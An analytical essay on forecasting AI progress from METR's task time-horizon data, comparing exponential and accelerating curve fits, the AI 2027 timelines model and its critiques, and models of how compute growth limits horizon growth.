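The slow exponential also fell short, since a line that doubles every 196.5 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes reaches only 3.4 hours by February 2026. The two-part model should have fallen short by a similar amount, because its projection for that period was close to METR's. Its distinctive claim, that growth flattens after July 2026, is hard to check on the same chart because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with those tasks. Even forecasters who knew the chart well were too cautious. The blog Planned Obsolescence, whose author now works at METR, published predictions for 2026 on 14 January and a month later described the ones about software engineering as much too conservative.

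The paper by Ge and colleagues has since appeared in a revised version, *Position*, at the machine-learning conference ICML. Its title has changed from a question about whether AI capabilities are increasing exponentially to a claim that they are not. In the abstract, Ge and colleagues still say that the inflection point has passed and that they are not making a rigorous forecast, but they now also call for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts. Epoch AI's test on unseen data is one such method, but none of its eight curves levels off, so it could detect an acceleration but not a plateau.

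### Four curves that fit equally well

A second reanalysis from February 2026, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026), reached a more modest conclusion. It used a method from educational testing that estimates every model's ability and every task's difficulty together. METR's own fit does not separately model differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length. Moss then modelled ability over time in four ways: as a straight line (which means an exponential horizon), an accelerating quadratic, a power law that could bend either way, and an S-curve with a ceiling.

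All four curves fitted the results on METR's new suite about equally well, judged by how well they would predict results left out of the fit, but their forecasts differed much more. The straight line implied a doubling time of 4.3 months, close to METR's figure since 2023. The table gives the average date at which each curve reaches a 50% horizon of one month and of 125 years, with 95% intervals in brackets. The 125-year horizon comes from a forecast of fully automated coding.

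| Curve | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

The straight line and the quadratic reach a one-month time horizon ten months apart, and a 125-year horizon 31 months apart. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, but the data had almost no effect on that date. Moss's dates for a one-month horizon look late compared with the June 2027 date calculated above from the same kind of line. Moss probably means a calendar month of about 730 hours, which takes 2.1 more doublings to reach than a 167-hour work month. That would explain more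 than half of the gap.

Thomas Kwa of METR objected in the comments that the data go back to GPT-2 in 2019. He guessed that over the whole period the best fits would be the straight line and a power law that bends only slightly upward. His objection is sensible because a curve that accelerates sharply after 2023 must have been nearly flat before then. Moss refitted the four curves to all the data and found that they were still almost tied. The older AI models did add a visible kink that none of the smooth curves could follow well. Moss thinks it is probably better to leave those models out, since they are so far from the period being forecast.

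A commenter, Korenblit, fitted two straight lines with a break between them as an alternative to a single line. The break fell in early 2024, and the slope after it was more than seven times as steep as before. Yet the broken line received only 64% of the weight in a direct comparison with the single line, which Korenblit called "a lean, not a clear win". Evidence from several datasets and later models makes the case for faster growth stronger than this comparison suggests. But METR's results alone don't determine the shape of the curve.

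The definition of success can matter as much as the shape of the curve. When Moss required an 80% chance of success on a randomly chosen task, the straight line reached a one-month horizon in October 2030, 25 months later than at 50%. Hard tasks cause much of the delay, because they pull the average success rate down more than easy ones push it up. Moss and Barry disagree about the size of the effect. Moss found 80% horizons roughly a tenth as long as METR's, while Barry's model of the same kind gave horizons about twice as long. Barry suspects that Moss counted the noise in task lengths that were estimated rather than timed as real variation in difficulty.

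Another way of measuring the horizon strengthens the case for a superexponential curve. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares each model's success rate with that of METR's human testers instead of with a fixed 50%. Horizons measured this way rise much more steeply, and a superexponential curve fits them better than it fits METR's. AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025, also used a superexponential curve.

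### Babies, birth rates and solar panels

When the data don't show which curve is right, forecasters need a default. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, criticizes the habit of extending an exponential indefinitely, which he calls the "trillion pound baby fallacy". A baby may double its weight in four months, but an eight-pound baby that kept doubling at that rate would weigh a trillion pounds at the age of twelve. Shortages of energy and chips could slow AI down, he argues, as could the limits of training for particular benchmarks and problems whose answers no program can check.

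The baby joke works because everyone knows how much adults weigh, but Marcus has no equivalent figure for AI. He lists plausible limits without estimating where any of them lies, so his list doesn't support any particular date for the end of the doubling.

A reader of Marcus's post raised a different objection, that linear progress looks exponential on a log scale. This is wrong because linear growth on a log-y chart rises steeply at first and then flattens. A steady straight line on that chart is evidence against linear growth.

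Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, accepts that every exponential eventually bends but objects to the assumption that it will bend now. United Nations demographers have repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates were about to level off, but the rates kept falling. Energy forecasters have made a similar mistake about solar power, repeatedly predicting a slowdown in growth that didn't happen. He thinks anyone who says AI will stop short of some level should explain the process that will stop it or, failing that, use a neutral rule about how long trends last.

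These examples show that forecasts of an imminent slowdown can fail year after year, but Alexander chose them because they were famous failures, so they don't show how often such forecasts fail. He does include one trend that stopped, the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engine and then stayed at about 3,500 km/h. The trend in OpenAI's 2018 chart was more than five years old when Amodei and Hernandez published the chart, and it also ended at about that time. A fair test, which Alexander doesn't provide, would collect many trends without looking at how they turned out, pick a date in each, and count how many slowed soon afterwards.

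He is also a little hard on Ge and colleagues, who said they were not making a rigorous forecast. But they did argue that the data did not support exponential growth even in the short term, and the next few months of data went against that claim.

### What Lindy's law assumes

Alexander's neutral rule is Lindy's law, which holds that a process will on average continue for about as long as it has already lasted. He dates the era of scaling from 2019, so it is seven years old in 2026. He therefore expects it to last another seven years and puts the chance that it ends within two years at 22%.

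That figure comes from a power law for survival. If a trend has lasted t years, its chance of lasting at least s more is

(t/(t + s))^k

With k equal to 1, t equal to 7 and s equal to 2, the trend has a 7/9, or 78%, chance of lasting another two years and a 22% chance of ending before then. The same formula gives it an even chance of lasting another seven years, so its median remaining life equals its age. But the law is often stated in terms of the mean. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signs of alien technology might last, defines it that way and proves that this definition also leads to a power law. The mean remaining life equals the age when k is 2, but is infinite when k is 1.

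The age of the trend is just as uncertain. Alexander says his rule predicts when a trend will next change shape, based on the time since it last did. If METR's trend changed shape in 2024, it was only about two years old in 2026.

| Trend counted from | Chance of a change within two years, k = 1 | Chance of a change within two years, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 22% | 40% |
| 2024 | 50% | 75% |

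The start date therefore affects this forecast as much as it affected the doubling time. The next change in the curve's shape could also be an acceleration, as the last one was.

Lindy's law also assumes that a trend becomes less likely to end as it ages, which is not true of many things. *Modelling the longevity of complex living systems* (2024) contrasts the power law with memoryless survival, in which the risk of ending is the same at every age. It finds that the fossil record of even-toed hoofed mammals, the group that includes deer and pigs, fits the memoryless pattern. Other things, such as people, become more fragile with age, and a trend that consumes a growing share of a limited budget may too.

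*Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* makes this criticism of the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, who proposed the version of the rule with k equal to 1. Gott was 46.3 years old in May 1993, so his rule gave him a one-in-three chance of living past 139. We can reject that without a detailed model of ageing because we know how long people normally live. The paper argues that a forecast should include any such known time scale from the start. Alexander largely agrees, since he recommends Lindy's law only to people who know nothing about the process. AI forecasters do know something about the process they are forecasting, including what data centres cost and how quickly companies can build them.

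## AI 2027: a forecast built on an accelerating curve

The best-known forecast to assume that METR's trend would bend upwards is AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, released in April 2025. In the story, which Scott Alexander wrote, an AI company has a "superhuman coder" by March 2027 and superintelligent AI arrives before the end of the year. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) describes the statistical models behind the March date. It defines a superhuman coder as a system that does the coding in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The system must also use so little compute that 5% of the company's total could run 30 copies for every research engineer on the staff.

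### From 15 minutes to a date

The simpler of their two models extends METR's 80% horizon until it reaches the length they think a superhuman coder needs. The table gives their central estimates, with 80% ranges in brackets. Months and years are working time, at 2,000 hours a year.

| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon in March 2025 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Doubling time in March 2025 | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) |
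| Required 80% horizon | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) |
| Chance that growth is exponential | 45% | 50% |
| Chance that growth accelerates | 45% | 40% |
| Chance that growth slows | 10% | 10% |

A computer draws values at random from these ranges thousands of times and calculates a date for each draw. If growth accelerates, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and if it slows, each takes 10% more. The forecast then adds about four months for making the system fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one month because companies' internal models are better than the public ones METR tests. It also assumes that AI increasingly speeds up AI research, which shortens the whole timeline.

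With Lifland's inputs, the model's median date was August 2027. His overall forecast, which allowed for factors outside the model, had a median of 2030, and Jurkovic's had a median of 2028. The group later added a note to its website saying that 2027 had been the most likely year and that its medians were somewhat later.

### Infinitely many doublings in 45 months

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less, the second takes 4.05 months and the third about 3.65. The times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them have a finite sum:

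4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5/(1 − 0.9) = 45 months

Counting from March 2025, the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028. The first n doublings take 45·(1 − 0.9^n) months, and the horizon after t months is

h = h₀·(1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

where h₀ is the starting horizon. The bracket reaches zero at 45 months whatever h₀ is, so the starting value has little effect on the date. The next table shows how long each curve takes to reach Lifland's ten years, before any help from AI in research.

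| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Exponential | Accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1 minute | 20.2 | 91 months | 40 months |
| 1 second | 26.1 | 117 months | 42 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 52.1 | 234 months | 45 months |

The required horizon also has little effect on the date if the curve is accelerating. Lifland's range for it, from one month to 1,200 years, covers a factor of 14,400. The exponential curve takes 62 months to cross that range, but the accelerating curve takes only 13. A forecaster who is very unsure what horizon a superhuman coder needs can therefore still get a fairly precise date, entirely because of the curve.

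The date depends instead on the first doubling time and on the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. At 5%, the horizon would become infinite after 90 months, and at 15%, after 30. The April 2025 model used 10% in every accelerating run.

### titotal's objections

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, a long examination of the model and its code. It reports that a Reddit user reran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds. The most common predicted date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

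A curve with such odd properties needs strong support, and titotal found little. Lifland and Jurkovic had pointed to the faster growth in METR's horizons since 2024, but that could have been a temporary bump or a new steady rate, and even real acceleration would not show that this curve was the right one. When titotal fitted the curve to METR's points, the predicted horizon went to infinity by 2030. Another three-parameter curve fitted about equally well and gave a horizon of a few months at that date.

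Lifland and Jurkovic had also argued that, for people, the step from one-month to two-month tasks seems smaller than the step from one-day to two-day tasks. titotal doubted that this holds for language models, which learn from examples, because there are far more tutorials for short jobs than for year-long ones. A third argument was that companies now release models sooner after training them. titotal showed that this counts against their case, because a shrinking delay brings releases closer together and makes the public chart climb faster than the underlying technology. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

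The runs labelled exponential accelerate too, because the model lets AI speed up research in every run. titotal ran the code backwards and found it implied that AI progress in early 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022. But Jurkovic himself estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3 to 30%.

The graph the group used to publicise the forecast did not come from the model. Its caption described each doubling as 15% easier than the last, while the model used 10%. The graph left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, which made the curve appear to fit better, and at first it showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15. Alexander and Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher in the group, had each cited new models that fell on this curve as early support for the forecast.

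Lifland put more weight on the second model, which starts from RE-Bench, the set of AI research tasks in METR's suite. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-curve to the best scores to estimate when AI would reach 1.5, roughly the level of the best human. The record at the time was about 0.6. They assumed a ceiling of about 2.0 and reported that moving it by 0.25 shifted the date by around half a year. titotal noted that AI would never reach 1.5 if the ceiling were 1.4, and that when the ceiling was fitted to the data instead of assumed, the scores were already close to their maximum. The simulation drew from ranges that the forecasters had chosen by judgement, partly informed by the fit, rather than using the fitted date itself.

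### What the forecasters conceded

The group paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and later answered at length in AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, which gives its views as of early December 2025. The largest error concerned the speed-up from AI research. The model starts with algorithmic progress running at 1.1 times its unaided rate and ends with 8.5 times. Halfway along, the code used the geometric mean of these two numbers, which is 3.06. Lifland had meant to interpolate only the extra speed, from 0.1 to 7.5, which gives

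1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87

Fixing this moved the median by nine months. The group also made changes that another critic, Peter Johnson, had suggested, including a better treatment of diminishing returns to research. Together, the corrections moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

The corrections nearly doubled the expected wait, from 28 months to 55, without any new data about AI. Readers of the original forecast could not see how much depended on one line of code and a few modelling choices. But a 30% chance of something so consequential within three years would still matter to anyone making plans, and this was the group's main defence. titotal had argued that people should not base life decisions on a model with such weak foundations. Lifland replied that nobody can avoid the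 question, since even someone deciding whether to go to law school relies on some view of when AI will transform the profession. He thought a flawed model combined with intuition was better than intuition alone.

The group admitted that its graph should have shown a run from the model, and it had since found another bug. The code made each doubling of the horizon's logarithm 15% easier, when it was meant to do this for each doubling of the horizon. The published curve was therefore higher in 2025 than the model's typical runs. New AI systems that landed on the curve were above the model's real prediction, so the group argued that it had understated the evidence for short timelines. Those results do favor shorter timelines, but, as the group also acknowledged, a few points above a curve mostly suggest that doublings are quick and provide little evidence about whether they are getting quicker.

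The group had a better answer on the 15-nanosecond start. It thinks the ease of a doubling depends on how capable AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, which the experiment had not done. On the accelerating curve, the doubling that ends at 15 minutes takes 5 months, and the one before it takes 5.6 months. A forecaster who starts at one minute should therefore use a first doubling time of 6.8 months, which makes the horizon become infinite 23 months later than in the original calculation. However, this correction does not make the date less sensitive to the 10% by which each doubling time shrinks.

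### Why they expect acceleration

The group was more confident in the accelerating curve after the exchange, and said it should have given acceleration more than the original 45%. It based this mainly on two conceptual arguments, because it considered the past data weak evidence either way.

One argument for an accelerating curve starts from METR's use of human time to measure tasks. An AI that succeeds at least 80% of the time on everything people can do, however long it takes them, has an infinite 80% horizon. If such a system ever exists, the horizon must go from finite to infinite in a finite time, which no exponential can do. METR's original paper makes the same point. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog, also a physicist, objected that a superhuman system needs only a longer horizon than one person could achieve in a lifetime. The group accepts that the horizon could be very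 large but finite, though it thinks this is less likely.

The other argument is that long tasks draw on shared skills. Very short tasks mostly test specialised knowledge, while long projects depend more on planning, breaking work into parts and noticing mistakes. An AI that acquires these skills should improve on many different long tasks at once, so moving from a horizon of 1,000 years to 2,000 should take less progress than moving from one minute to two.

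Both arguments make it plausible that the curve eventually accelerates, but neither shows that it does so at the task lengths METR can measure. Lifland's intuition is that substantial acceleration begins somewhere between weeks and months. He compared the difficulty of different steps without looking at what his answers implied for the model, and his answers made the step from one week to four weeks about a third easier than the step from one hour to four hours. Over that range, each doubling is 7% easier than the one before, compared with 30% between weeks and years. If he is right, METR's data, which stop at about a day, cannot yet confirm or refute the part of the curve that determines the forecast.

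### The rebuilt model and its revisions

On 31 December 2025 the group replaced both models with the AI Futures Model. In the new model, the horizon grows with effective compute instead of calendar time, and the median assumption is that each doubling of the horizon takes 8% less effective compute than the last. The model forecasts when AI will reach the "automated coder" milestone, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Kokotajlo's median forecast for this was late 2029.

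Three months later, Kokotajlo moved his forecast to the middle of 2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Kokotajlo had lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder needed, from three years to one. The group had also lowered its estimate of the current doubling time, from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5.

By a rough calculation, shortening the first doubling time brings the date forward by seven to eleven months, while cutting the required horizon from three years to one brings it forward by about three. The calculation assumes that the curve starts from Opus 4.6's published 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, that each doubling takes 8% less time than the last, and that AI gives no help with research. Although the cut in the required horizon matters less, it is the less satisfactory change, because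 no measurement can yet show what horizon would be enough.

The group has since said much the same. In their August 2026 *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead named two "huge weaknesses" of their time-horizon method. The first is that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. The second is that people disagree strongly about acceleration, which leads to vastly different dates. The update added two other measures, AI company revenue and coding uplift, and the authors prefer uplift. Coding uplift is how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. If AI makes engineers 20% faster, the uplift is 1.2, and the method extends the extra 0.2 along an exponential until it reaches the level expected of an automated coder. This still requires a doubling time and a threshold, but uplift is much closer to what they want to forecast.

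### Behind the scenario, but ahead of most forecasters

The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario and judged that AI progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. A later assessment put it nearer 75%. Taken literally, a 65% pace would put the superhuman coder 35 months after publication instead of 23, in March 2028 instead of March 2027. A 75% pace would put it in late 2027. Self-grading is not ideal, and Sarma and colleagues count the shortage of resolved forecasts and of independent checks on influential models among the field's main weaknesses. However, the group did report a result unfavorable to itself, that its forecast had been too aggressive.

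Other forecasters mostly erred in the opposite direction, underestimating progress. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the 2020 report on biological anchors, predicted on Planned Obsolescence that the best 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. The long-run trend from Opus 4.5's five hours implied slightly less than 20 hours, but she went higher in case growth had sped up. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. If the horizon kept doubling every 4.5 months from there, it would pass 60 hours by the end of the year. Cotra does not take the 12 hours literally, but she concluded that she had underestimated AI again. The Forecasting Research Institute has found that the median expert on its AI survey panel also underestimates progress on benchmarks.

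The April 2025 model did well on the quantity it extrapolated. The best 80% horizon on METR's chart reached 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026, fourteen months after the model's starting point. The table compares that figure with the accelerating curve and three exponentials, all starting from 15 minutes and excluding any speed-up from AI research.

| Curve | May 2026 | March 2027 | March 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
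| Doubling every 7.5 months | 55 min | 2 h 18 min | 7 h |
| Doubling every 4.5 months | 2 h 10 min | 10 h | 64 h |
| Doubling every 3.85 months | 3 h 6 min | 19 h | 163 h |
| 4.5 months, then 10% less each time | 2 h 54 min | 38 h | 9,900 h |

The first row uses METR's long-run doubling time for the 80% horizon, and its forecast grew much too slowly. The last two rows differ by only 12 minutes in May 2026, far less than the error in METR's measurements, but by a factor of 60 in March 2028. The exponential in the third row reaches Lifland's ten years in June 2030, more than two years after the accelerating curve. Fourteen months of success therefore support the model's initial doubling time but are almost no evidence for the acceleration that produced its early dates. Measurements from 2027 would be far more informative, provided METR has tasks long enough to make them.

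### The November 2026 update

In November 2026 the group brought its forecasts forward again, this time because of METR's investigation into how much AI was accelerating work at Anthropic, rather than a time horizon. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not be surprising, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this puts the AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August even Kokotajlo, who had the shortest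 timelines in the group, had given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

If METR is right, the feedback from AI to AI research, which titotal considered badly justified in the original model, has arrived earlier than the scenario assumed. The evidence comes from one company, however, and its range is wide. At the bottom of METR's range, with the same 80% share, AI would be adding only about a quarter to the pace of progress. Some of the analysis is also unavailable to outsiders. According to the blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted the part about possible bottlenecks, and the case for a general acceleration rests partly on models that the company has not released. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

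Progress can also be ahead of the scenario on one measure and behind it on another. Naam finds that the tasks AI completes inside OpenAI are far shorter than AI 2027 projected. The two findings are compatible, because a company might speed up its research considerably with systems that still need frequent help. But they have different implications for the next milestone, since a superhuman AI researcher has to work without human help.

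In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agrees that timelines should shorten but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He warns against planning only for that year, because small differences in how fast progress accelerates can change the dates greatly.

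## Forecasting by date when progress depends on compute

A forecaster who extends a trend by date assumes that whatever drives it will keep growing at the same rate. For METR's time horizons, the most obvious driver is compute, and Lohn and Musser's cost calculation shows why fast growth in compute cannot last indefinitely. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) worked out how slower growth in compute would affect the horizon.

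### From compute growth to horizon growth

Their model has two equations. The first relates the horizon to effective compute:

Y = F(A·C)

Y is the 50% horizon, C is training compute and A measures how much better algorithms multiply its effect. F can be any smooth function. The second equation describes how algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·E^λ

E is experimental compute, which developers use to test ideas rather than to train the final model. The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Economists use this equation for research in general, usually with researchers as the input. Whitfill and colleagues use compute instead because they assume that a shortage of compute, not of people, limits progress.

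Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of A, which is proportional to E^λ/A^β. This rate can stay constant only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so in the long run algorithms grow λ/β times as fast as experimental compute. In the first equation, the growth rate of the horizon is the growth rate of C plus that of A, multiplied by γ, the percentage by which the horizon rises for each 1% of extra effective compute. If training and experiments each take a constant share of a company's research and development (R&D) compute, then

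growth of horizon = γ·(1 + λ/β)·(growth of R&D compute)

From 2019 to 2025, the horizon and R&D compute both grew at roughly constant rates. In the model this means that γ was constant too, which makes F a power law. If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. (These are logarithmic rates, so half of 4x a year is 2x a year.)

The historical data alone can't show that compute caused the horizon to grow. OpenAI's staff also grew during those years, and any input that grows steadily will fit a steady trend in the horizon.

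### A test on models of different sizes

Whitfill and colleagues therefore compared models within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family comes in several sizes, which its developer trained with different amounts of compute but nearly the same method. The researchers ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR normally does, and inferred other horizons from benchmark scores.

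On a log-log chart of horizon against training compute, a single slope for all the groups of points explained 91% of the variation within them, over about four orders of magnitude of compute. The largest models fell somewhat below the line, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which left the largest model with too little data for its size. Adjusting for this raised the share of variation explained to 95%. The estimated slope, γ, is about 0.45, so ten times the training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long if algorithms stay the same.

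This is reasonable evidence for the power law, though Whitfill and colleagues do not call it decisive. It tests only the first equation. In the second, compute improves algorithms, and this accounts for nearly half of the predicted growth if λ/β is about 0.95, an estimate they cite for OpenAI. If algorithms instead kept improving at their old rate regardless of compute, halving compute growth would slow the horizon's growth by only about a quarter.

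They also tried a version in which algorithmic progress depends on both researchers and compute. With OpenAI's staff still growing 1.6x a year, halving compute growth slowed the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Faster hiring would make the slowdown smaller still.

### A delay of seven years

Whitfill and colleagues estimated future compute from OpenAI's own spending projection, which Efrati and Muppidi reported in September 2025 in *OpenAI’s $350 Billion Computing Cost Problem*. They assumed that chips would keep getting cheaper at the past rate. Under these assumptions, OpenAI's compute grows at about its historical pace until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Their model forecasts a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 under simple extrapolation. At 80% reliability, the model's date is seven years later than the extrapolated one.

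A short formula explains why the second delay is longer:

delay = (N − N₀)·(d₂ − d₁)

N is the number of doublings needed, N₀ is the number completed before the slowdown, and d₁ and d₂ are the doubling times before and after it. An 80% horizon is about a fifth as long as a 50% horizon, so reaching a given length at 80% takes 2.3 more doublings, all at the slow pace. Those doublings add about three years to the delay, which implies the doubling time rises from seven months to roughly 23 (the published delays are in whole years). Compute would then grow about 1.4x a year, close to what cheaper chips would provide if OpenAI's budget stopped growing.

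The forecast starts from METR's old seven-month doubling time, but the horizon has since grown much faster. The next table starts from the best 80% horizon of May 2026 (3 hours 6 minutes) and a doubling time of 4.5 months. In January 2028 the doubling time rises to 15 months, the same proportional slowdown as before.

| 80% horizon | No slowdown | With slowdown | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month (167 hours) | Mid-2028 | August 2029 | 1.1 years |
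| One year (2,000 hours) | Late 2029 | Early 2034 | 4.3 years |
| Ten years (20,000 hours) | Early 2031 | Spring 2038 | 7.2 years |

At the faster pace, most of the doublings needed for a one-month horizon happen before 2028. A seven-year delay now applies to a ten-year horizon, the length Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need.

The faster pace is also a problem for the model. The horizon's growth rate rose by about three-quarters around 2024, but Whitfill and colleagues' series for OpenAI shows compute growing steadily through 2025. The ratio between the two growth rates must therefore have changed, and it could change again in either direction. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that the delay in reaching a one-week horizon at 50% reliability would grow from two years to seven if returns to compute diminish, as the largest Llama and Qwen models weakly suggest.

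OpenAI's spending plans have also risen. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that the company told investors in February 2026 it would spend around $600 billion on compute by 2030, but a July presentation put the figure at $856 billion. Stan warns that the July figure may cover more kinds of infrastructure. In between, Hess (2026) reported a projection of $750 billion in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*.

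Higher spending shortens the delay by making the slowdown milder or later. Suppose OpenAI had 43% more R&D compute at the end of the decade than Whitfill and colleagues assumed, the same increase as from $600 billion to $856 billion. If the horizon grows in proportion to compute, it would be 43% longer, or half a doubling ahead. At 23 months per doubling, a given milestone would arrive about a year earlier.

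But the model counts only R&D compute, while the totals also include the cost of serving customers. According to The Decoder, nearly $440 billion of an earlier $665 billion OpenAI forecast was for training. OpenAI also has to fund this spending. CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* says the $122 billion the company raised in March is on track to run out by 2028, the year the model's slowdown begins.

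### Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5

Until 2025, each new generation of GPT used about 100 times as much training compute as the last. GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less than GPT-4.5, released that February, but was better at coding, search and many other useful tasks. On a chart of ability at these tasks against training compute, GPT-5 would probably be above GPT-4.5 and to its left.

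Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains this by the difference between two stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns from a huge collection of text. Post-training then shapes what it does with that knowledge, and includes the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models. Until recently, most developers spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found effective ways to use more compute in post-training, so a model needed only about a tenth of the pre-training to perform equally well. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training could match an earlier one with $200 million, with $2 million of post-training in each case.

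OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI lacked the time, the training data and the compute for experiments, and that it was under pressure from competitors to release something soon.

Post-training could grow fast because it started from a small base. Epoch AI cites one estimate of tenfold growth every four months. The table starts with 100 units of pre-training and one of post-training, and holds pre-training fixed.

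| Month | Post-training | Total | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 101 | |
| 4 | 10 | 110 | 9% |
| 8 | 100 | 200 | 82% |
| 12 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 450% |

The first tenfold increase in post-training compute barely raises total training compute, but the third multiplies the total by more than five. Epoch AI therefore wrote in September 2025 that post-training could not keep growing at this rate for much more than a year. After that, developers would have to make the whole training run larger again. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5.

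Whitfill and colleagues base their forecast on all R&D compute, so GPT-5 doesn't refute it. OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, because experiments used much more compute than final training runs. But GPT-5 conflicts with the forecast's simplifying assumption that experiments and final training runs keep constant shares of R&D compute. It also shows that using the largest training runs to forecast the best models can mislead. Most of the leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, while the compute used in the largest runs grew 5x a year.

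Many in the industry interpret GPT-5 as a pause in pre-training growth rather than its end. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025. Pre-training GPT-5 with 10^27 FLOP, as the old pattern implied, would have occupied around half of them for three months. Josh You did not expect a pre-training run of that size until 2027. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, argued that growth in pre-training was on hold until the easy gains from reasoning had run out.

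The best historical argument for extending the line is that when one use of compute became too expensive, researchers found another that gave larger gains for less money, and measured ability kept rising. OpenAI's 2018 account of moving from a few graphics chips to hundreds describes a similar change. However, nobody could have predicted reasoning models from a chart of pre-training compute, and a forecaster who counts on another such discovery is assuming more than continued investment.

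### Longer runs and a larger share of the chips

A developer can increase training compute without buying more chips by running its existing chips for longer. Epoch AI finds that the training time of leading language models has grown 1.4x a year since 2020. Training times cannot keep growing like this, because a competitor who starts later can use better chips and algorithms. Beyond about nine months, it makes more sense to start later than to train for longer. On current trends, training runs will reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

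Without the factor of 1.4, growth in training compute would fall from 5x a year to about 3.6x. Epoch AI also estimates that longer runs accounted for about a third of growth since 2018. Removing a third of the current logarithmic rate would leave growth of 2.9x a year. Developers could compensate by using more chips at once. The limit doesn't reduce a company's total R&D compute, since chips that finish one run can start on another job.

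The number of chips is a harder constraint. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20%. OpenAI's compute had been growing about 4x a year, while the world's total grew 3x in 2025. If two companies with a 20% share grow their compute 4x a year while the total grows 3x a year, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five.

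Once the leading companies use most of the world's chips, their computing power can't grow much faster than the total supply. If its growth fell from 4x to 3x a year, the horizon's growth would slow by about a fifth under Whitfill and colleagues' rule. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* finds that quarterly sales of AI computing power have grown 2.5x a year since 2024. If the supply grew at that rate, the horizon's growth would slow by a third. Both slowdowns are much milder than the one in the November 2025 forecast.

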